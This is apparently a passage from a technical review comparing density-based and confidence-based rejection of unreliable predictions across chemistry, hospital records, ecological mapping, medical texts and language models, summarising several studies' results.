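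Hofman and colleagues simulated a region that starts without data and then fills up, using loan applications instead of images. A random forest learned from one application at a time. The first 2,000 applicants were all at least 40 years old and earned at least $75,000. Later applicants were all younger and earned less, but the rule for approving loans stayed the same. The forest's epistemic uncertainty rose briefly, then fell as it learned from the new group. When the applicants changed gradually instead, epistemic uncertainty barely responded, so a rejector based on it would have given little warning of the first unfamiliar applicants.

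## Tests in chemistry, medicine, mapping and language models

Chemists use models to predict the properties of molecules that nobody has made yet, and hospitals apply models to patients from places that supplied no training data. Both fields therefore routinely make predictions where training data are sparse. Their inputs are also often tables of measured quantities, and distances between these are more meaningful than distances between pixels.

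### The applicability domain

Chemists trust a model only on a limited set of inputs, which they call its applicability domain. The OECD's principles for models that predict a compound's activity from its structure require a valid model to have such a domain, according to *Efficiency of different measures for defining the applicability domain of classification models* (Klingspohn, Mathea and colleagues, 2017). It is less clear how to draw the domain's boundary.

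*Explainable random forest predictions of polyester biodegradability using high-throughput biodegradation data* adopts a three-part framework. A prediction is valid if the input's features appeared in the training data, reliable if enough similar data support it, and decidable if it clearly favours one answer. Reliability here is close to density, and decidability is close to class confidence.

Many chemists use only one of the three. *Machine Learning Modeling for ABC Transporter Efflux and Inhibition* places a compound outside the domain if its predicted probability lies between 0.4 and 0.6, which amounts to Chow's threshold on the top class probability. *PROFIS*, a method for designing new molecules, instead uses the average similarity to the three nearest training molecules. It searches for molecules that the classifier predicts with high confidence, so a confidence threshold would reject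 almost none of them, even those on which the classifier is overconfident.

### Novelty and class probability on randomly split data

Klingspohn and colleagues compared novelty measures with confidence measures on ten public data sets, using six types of classifier. The novelty measures were distances or similarities to the five nearest training compounds. The confidence measures were class probabilities and related scores from the classifier.

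They judged each score by a different area under the ROC curve from the one used to detect foreign inputs. It measures how well the score and the predicted class together separate the two classes. They ranked compounds assigned to the first class above those assigned to the second, with the most reliable predictions at the top of the first group and at the bottom of the second. If the classifier is accurate, even a random order within each group gives an area well above 0.5.

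In the Ames data, on whether compounds cause mutations in bacteria, a random forest classified 82.3% of one class and 77.0% of the other correctly. A random order therefore gives an area of 0.797, the average of the two, while a perfect order would give 0.959. The class probability reached 0.87, nearly half of the possible gain over a random order. The best novelty measure, the cosine similarity to the neighbours, reached 0.81. The average distance to the neighbours reached 0.79, no better than a random order.

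With random forests, ordering predictions by class probability beat a random order on all ten data sets, while ordering them by the best novelty measure did so on five. For all six classifiers, every confidence measure had a better average rank than every novelty measure.

Klingspohn and colleagues explain that an isolated compound may lie on the correct side of the class boundary and far from it, as in the earlier example with two normal distributions. They also suspect that distances work poorly with many inputs, and most of the data sets described each molecule by 166 structural features. But one data set, on whether compounds pass from the blood into the brain, used only nine physical and chemical properties. The class probability did better there too, with every classifier.

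The way the data were split also favours confidence measures. Klingspohn and colleagues randomly divided nine of the ten data sets into training and test sets, so most test compounds probably had close relatives in the training data. The comparison therefore shows which score ranks errors better within one distribution, but hardly tests the scores on new kinds of compounds.

Even a good confidence measure helps little when the classifier is poor. On liver toxicity data, the random forest's class probability had an area under the curve of only 0.59, and rejecting the least confident predictions would have removed few errors.

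### Density when whole clusters are missing

Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, tested density on inputs that differ more from the training data. They used four data sets on the properties of materials and one synthetic set, and repeatedly held out whole clusters of inputs. Their score compares a kernel density estimate at the new input with its highest value on the training inputs:

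d(x) = 1 − p̂(x) / (highest p̂ on the training inputs)

A score of 0 indicates that an input is in the densest part of the training data. The kernel is zero beyond its bandwidth, so any input farther than one bandwidth from every training input scores exactly 1.

They counted a prediction as good if its error was smaller than the average error from always predicting the mean. They then measured how well low values of d identified the good predictions, using the area under the precision-recall curve. The baseline for this measure is the share of predictions that are good. Density beat the baseline in all 20 combinations of data set and model. The gain ranged from 0.08 for a support vector model of superconductors to 0.48 for a support vector model of diffusion.

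Schultz and colleagues also report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of over 0.7 in 18 of the 20 combinations. These scores are weaker evidence than they appear, because accepting every input already gives an F1 score of 0.77 if 62% of the predictions are good. In seven combinations, the chosen threshold accepted practically every input, as shown by its recall of 1.00 and a precision equal to the baseline.

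Density was better at finding very bad predictions than very good ones. On the synthetic data, it identified a random forest's good predictions with a precision of 0.93 under the original definition of good. When Schultz and colleagues required errors a hundred times smaller, the precision was only 0.19 at the best threshold. A user who needs extremely accurate predictions therefore cannot select them by density alone.

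They also used density to check the uncertainty estimates. Each model was an ensemble whose spread they had calibrated on held-out data. They grouped the inputs by d and tested whether the spread matched the actual errors in each group. For random forests, a threshold on d perfectly separated the groups with useful uncertainty estimates from the others on all five data sets. For ensembles of linear regressions, the threshold often failed, and on the synthetic data no group had useful estimates. The perfect results are partly due to the small number of groups and to fitting the threshold on the same groups, but they still suggest that density can also show where an uncertainty estimate is unreliable.

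Schultz and colleagues did not compare rejecting by density with rejecting by the ensemble's spread, so their results do not contradict those of Klingspohn and colleagues, who tested both kinds of score but with little shift. *Machine Learning Materials Properties with Accurate Predictions, Uncertainty Estimates, Domain Guidance* (2024) includes the density thresholds in online models for 33 properties.

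Rejection can have little benefit when few test inputs are unusual. *Odor-Sight*, a neural network for predicting odorant activity, was wrong on 35 of the 380 held-out compounds inside its domain (9.2%) and 6 of the 40 outside it (15%). Rejecting those 40 lowered the error rate only from 9.8% to 9.2%, and with only six errors outside the domain, the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. Across all 420 compounds, the novelty score ranked errors above correct predictions with an AUROC of 0.738 when computed in the network's third layer, but 0.51 in the final pooled layer. Pooling averages over the molecule's atoms, which apparently removed the unusual details.

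### Spectra, movements and heartbeats

An early direct comparison under real novelty came from Pires, Barandas and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Knowledge Uncertainty Estimation for Open Set Recognition*. They estimated a separate density for every feature within each class. For an input with P features, let d_j be the density of feature j in the predicted class, divided by that feature's highest density in the class. The score is

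KUE(x) = 1 − (d_1 · d_2 · … · d_P)^(1/P)

If two features are at 0.9 and 0.4 of their peak densities, the score is 1 − √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.4. Estimating one feature at a time requires far less data than estimating a joint density, but it misses unusual combinations. A height of 190 cm and a weight of 50 kg are both fairly common in adults, but they rarely occur in the same person. The P-th root also reduces the effect of a single unusual value. If 49 of 50 features are at their peaks and one has a ten-billionth of its peak density, the score is only 0.37.

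Pires and colleagues trained random forests on four data sets, each time leaving out one or more classes, and then tested whether the scores could detect inputs from the missing classes. The table shows the average AUROC:

| Data | Held-out groups | Per-feature density | Top class probability | Disagreement between trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectra of microbes | 8 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Movements recorded by smartphone | 9 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
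| Handwritten digits | 10 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Fetal heart rate | 2 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.48 |

Density was best on three of the four, and its AUROC was at least 0.5 in all 29 tests. When the missing group was two species of yeast and nearly all the known classes were bacteria, density had an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.37 for the top class probability. When the missing class was Salmonella, the top class probability did better, at 0.86 compared with 0.74 for density. Salmonella is closely related to several of the known bacteria, so the forest probably divided its votes among them. The top class probability tends to be low for a new class that lies between known ones, but it can be high for a new class far from all of them.

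Pires and colleagues also tested rejection, with 15% of the test inputs drawn from missing classes. They first rejected the inputs with the most unusual features, using a threshold at the 95% quantile of the training scores, and then rejected by the total entropy of the forest's predictions. On the microbes, this combination was always at least as accurate as entropy alone, and the gain was clearest for the groups on which density had been the better detector. This is direct evidence that density can add useful information to predictive uncertainty when some inputs come from missing classes.

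### Unusual patients

*Trust Issues* (Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà, 2020) tested whether models used in intensive care can recognise patients unlike those they were trained on. It used two collections of American hospital records, MIMIC-III from one hospital in Boston and eICU from many hospitals. The models used 588 statistics on a patient's first 48 hours of care, such as the lowest heart rate, to predict whether the patient would die in hospital.

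Ulmer and colleagues compared uncertainty scores from single networks, Monte Carlo dropout and several kinds of ensemble with two simple alternatives: a Gaussian density model based on principal components, and an autoencoder. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, so a large reconstruction error indicates an unusual patient.

The first test multiplied one randomly chosen statistic by a factor between 10 and 10,000. As the factor grew, most of the uncertainty scores indicated less uncertainty, and their AUROC fell far below 0.5, while the density model and the autoencoder improved. Hein and colleagues had proved that this growth in confidence occurs in ReLU networks, and a misplaced decimal point could trigger it.

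The second test held out groups of patients, for example by sex, ethnicity or diagnosis. Neither approach worked, except on newborns. Many of the groups differed from the training patients in most of the statistics when each statistic was tested separately, but their patients were still mixed in among the training patients.

The third test used each collection as foreign data for the other. The density model and the autoencoder did best, because the two collections hardly overlapped.

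The results for mortality prediction show how much these detections were worth. The AUC here is the probability that the model ranks a patient who died above one who survived:

| Test patients | Did density help to detect them? | Typical AUC for mortality |
|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training data | – | 0.85 |
| The other collection of hospitals | Yes | 0.87 |
| Emergency admissions, held out | No | 0.71 to 0.75 |
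| Newborns, held out | Yes | 0.34 to 0.38 |

Rejecting the newborns would have prevented many errors, but rejecting the other collection would have withheld predictions that were as good as usual. The model was clearly worse on emergency patients, yet they received ordinary values on every score. Emergency admissions made up 87% of the data, so holding them out also left much less to train on, which may explain part of the drop in performance. Ulmer and colleagues interpret the tests as a failure of uncertainty estimation. Their mortality figures also show that detecting patients unlike those in the training data can be quite different from detecting bad predictions.

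### A larger comparison on hospital records

Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023), in *Unmasking the Chameleons*, extended these tests to seven density-based methods and 17 detectors that use a trained classifier. The two studies share an author. The table shows the AUROC for models trained on MIMIC-IV, a later version of the Boston records. In the columns for care unit and age, the training patients were those first admitted to the cardiac unit and those over 70, respectively:

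| Score | Other hospitals | Other care units | Younger patients | One value × 10 | One value × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local outlier factor | 0.992 | 0.735 | 0.553 | 0.784 | 0.869 |
| Principal-component density | 0.998 | 0.751 | 0.568 | 0.769 | 0.866 |
| Normalizing flow | 0.874 | 0.318 | 0.516 | 0.538 | 0.757 |
| Mahalanobis score, ResNet | 0.997 | 0.740 | 0.554 | 0.724 | 0.854 |
| Top class probability, ResNet | 0.195 | 0.650 | 0.539 | 0.522 | 0.231 |
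| Top class probability, transformer | 0.661 | 0.776 | 0.534 | 0.484 | 0.629 |

The ResNet's class probability was again worse than chance at detecting the most extreme inputs. But the Mahalanobis score, computed from features of the same type of network, was nearly as good as a separate density model. The features therefore contained evidence of extreme inputs that was lost in the class probability. The transformer's class probability avoided the worst failures but was still not a good detector of extreme values.

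Simple density models did better than the flow on these columns. The flow ranked patients from other care units as more familiar than the training patients, the same kind of error that flows make with images of house numbers. With eICU as the training data, however, it detected the other collection almost perfectly. *In-Context Density Estimation for Tabular Data* (2026) also supports simple models. On ADBench, a collection of data sets for anomaly detection, a Gaussian mixture had an average AUROC of 0.879 and nearest neighbours 0.871, both close behind the paper's new neural method.

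Azizmalayeri and colleagues conclude that far-OOD detection is almost solved for such records, while near-OOD detection is still an open problem. But their tests do not measure errors among the accepted patients. An AUROC of 0.55 for detecting younger patients is a problem only if the model predicts less accurately for them than for others.

### The area of applicability in maps

Mapmakers have a similar problem. Ecologists may measure soil or vegetation at a few hundred sites, then use satellite images and climate records to predict it across a continent. The sites often cluster near roads and research stations, so parts of the continent have conditions not found at any site.

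In 2021 Hanna Meyer and Edzer Pebesma proposed the area of applicability, the part of a map where the error measured in cross-validation can be expected to hold. They standardise each predictor, multiply it by its importance in the trained model, and compute

dissimilarity = distance to the nearest training site / average distance between training sites

The threshold is the largest dissimilarity that occurs between sites in different cross-validation folds, leaving out extreme values.

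Suppose elevation has an importance of 3 and soil acidity an importance of 1, and the average weighted distance between sites is 4. A place that differs from its nearest site only by one standard deviation in elevation has a dissimilarity of 3/4 = 0.75. A place that differs only by two standard deviations in acidity has a dissimilarity of 2/4 = 0.5, although it would be farther away without the weights.

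Weighting predictors by importance gives the distance some information about the target, which a plain density score lacks. This helps when an unimportant predictor would otherwise dominate the distance. But importance is averaged over the training sites. If acidity hardly mattered at those sites but is decisive in an unsampled wetland, its low weight makes the wetland look more familiar than it is. The weights also don't reveal noise at well-sampled places.

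The distance to the nearest training site does not show whether one site or fifty are nearby. Later versions therefore also count the training sites within the threshold distance, which gives a measure of local data density. The variance of a local average depends more directly on this count than on the distance to the nearest site.

### Diagnoses from medical texts

Language models make it possible to test density in a network's features on text. Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts*, fine-tuned language models as classifiers on hospital notes, records of outpatient visits and texts by people with possible depression or anxiety. They compared the scores by how much they improved accuracy over the first half of the rejections (for diagnosis codes, by the F1 score), scaled so that 0 is random rejection and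 1 is the ideal order:

| Score | Death in hospital | Outpatient diagnosis | Diagnosis codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top class probability | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Average probability under dropout | 0.48 | 0.44 | −0.23 |
| Mahalanobis score | 0.37 | −0.06 | 0.26 |
| DDU feature density | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Robust density estimate | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Hybrid with robust density | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
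| Newer hybrid with DDU | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.34 |

On outpatient diagnoses, the Mahalanobis score and DDU were no better than random, while the class probability was useful. This is probably because a short note often fits several diagnoses, which density does not measure. On the other two tasks, density was about as good as the class probability, so it can be useful on text from a familiar source. Dropout was among the best scores for predicting death but was worse than random for diagnosis codes, a task in which each note can have several correct labels.

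The hybrid scores combine density with an estimate of ambiguity, and Vazhentsev and colleagues tune the combination on validation data. A hybrid was best on two of the three tasks, but a different one of the six versions won each time. Choosing the winner after the test overstates the gain a user should expect. The hybrids' more reliable advantage is that none of the six failed on any of these tasks, whereas several single scores did.

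The tests on mental health used small data sets, and the results were too noisy to support many conclusions. On essays about depression, the class probability scored 0.53, compared with 0.10 for the Mahalanobis score. On one of the anxiety sets, the Mahalanobis score was higher, at 0.11 compared with −0.29, but each figure varied by about 0.15 between runs.

### Low-data regions in a very large training set

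A hospital can check how many patients in its training data resemble a new one. Companies that train large language models use trillions of words of text and seldom publish it, so outsiders cannot measure how much training data lies near a prompt.

Even with access to the training texts, someone would still have to define which prompts count as "near" them. Almost every long prompt is unique, yet models answer many of them correctly. A more useful measure is how often the training texts contained the information needed for the answer. "In what year did the church in this village burn down?" is ordinary English, but the answer may appear in one document or in none. An oddly worded question about the capital of France is a rarer sequence of words but much easier to answer. For a language model, a low-data region is therefore better understood as a shortage of evidence about a fact, a language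 or a type of task than as a rare string of words.

In practice, a density score for a language model needs a smaller reference set. A developer can fit a Gaussian to the model's internal vectors for a set of prompts and measure the Mahalanobis distance of each new prompt. If the reference prompts are the ones used to test the model, a large distance means that the measured error rate may not apply, as with a map outside its area of applicability. A small distance does not show that the model will answer correctly. For example, the question about the village church would lie close to thousands of questions that the model answered correctly.

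### Confident errors in language models

Most practical scores for language models use the spread of the answers instead. To compute semantic entropy, one samples several answers to the same question, groups those with the same meaning and calculates the entropy over the groups. The entropy is high if the answers name five different years and zero if they all name the same year, even if that year is wrong.

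Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, measured how often this matters in four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. As an alternative, they trained a probe, a simple linear classifier that predicts from the model's internal vectors for the question whether its answer will be correct. The training required questions with known answers. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the AUROC for detecting wrong answers was:

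| Model | Semantic entropy | Correctness probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 |

For Qwen, many answers had almost zero entropy, and some of them were wrong. Samples from one model can share an error, as members of an ensemble can. The probe often gave those wrong answers a higher risk. Entropy and the probe's risk score had a rank correlation of only 0.34 to 0.54, so Phillips and colleagues combined them with a logistic regression, which usually improved on entropy alone.

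The difference was largest when the user required a low error rate. With the combined scores, Ministral could answer a useful share of the biomedical questions while keeping its error rate below 15%, which it could not do with the entropy scores alone. On the hardest set, which consisted of medical exam questions, adding the probe to semantic entropy did not reliably help meet a target error rate, perhaps because the probe becomes hard to calibrate when the model is often wrong.

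Phillips and colleagues tested no density score, so the result does not show that density would find the errors that entropy misses. Their probe uses the same kind of internal vectors as a Mahalanobis score, but it learns from labels which directions are related to errors. The experiments also cover only short answers from small models, and larger models may fail differently.

A model may also lack evidence because the input itself contains too little. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model, on 300 questions about videos and reduced the number of frames from about 18 to 6. The model's median stated confidence stayed at 0.9, and the paper concludes that the confidence does not track the available information. But at the same confidence threshold, the error rate stayed at about 9% while coverage fell from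 63.7% to 53.7%. The model therefore lowered its confidence on enough questions to keep the error rate stable, even though the median did not change.

### Conditions that favour each approach

Which method worked better depended most clearly on where the test inputs came from. Class probabilities ranked errors better than density when training and test compounds came from the same random split. Density was better at detecting corrupted measurements, patients from other hospitals, and most new classes far from the known ones. When a new class lay between known classes, as Salmonella did, the class probability could be better. The benefit for prediction also depends on whether the shift in the data causes errors, which it did for newborns but not for patients from other hospitals.

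Density is easier to estimate with few variables, but the number of variables did not determine which method did better in these comparisons. The class probability outperformed density with only nine chemical properties as inputs, and density detected corrupted records even when hundreds of statistics described each one.

**Meaningful coordinates.** Density-based rejection requires a scale on which foreign inputs are far from the training data, as a heart rate multiplied by 1,000 would be on any reasonable scale. The layer used to compute a score can matter as much as the formula, as it did in the odour model. None of these studies compared the same rejectors on meaningful and arbitrary versions of the same variables, so it is unknown how much meaningful coordinates help.

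Scores that use the labels have an advantage when ambiguous cases make the targets noisy. The outpatient diagnoses fit this pattern, although nobody measured how much of the prediction error came from noise.

The studies don't separate these conditions. The chemical comparison had many variables and little shift, while the hospital tests had strong shifts but mostly measured detection instead of errors. An experiment that changed one condition at a time, with both kinds of rejector and the same predictor, would show more clearly which condition matters.
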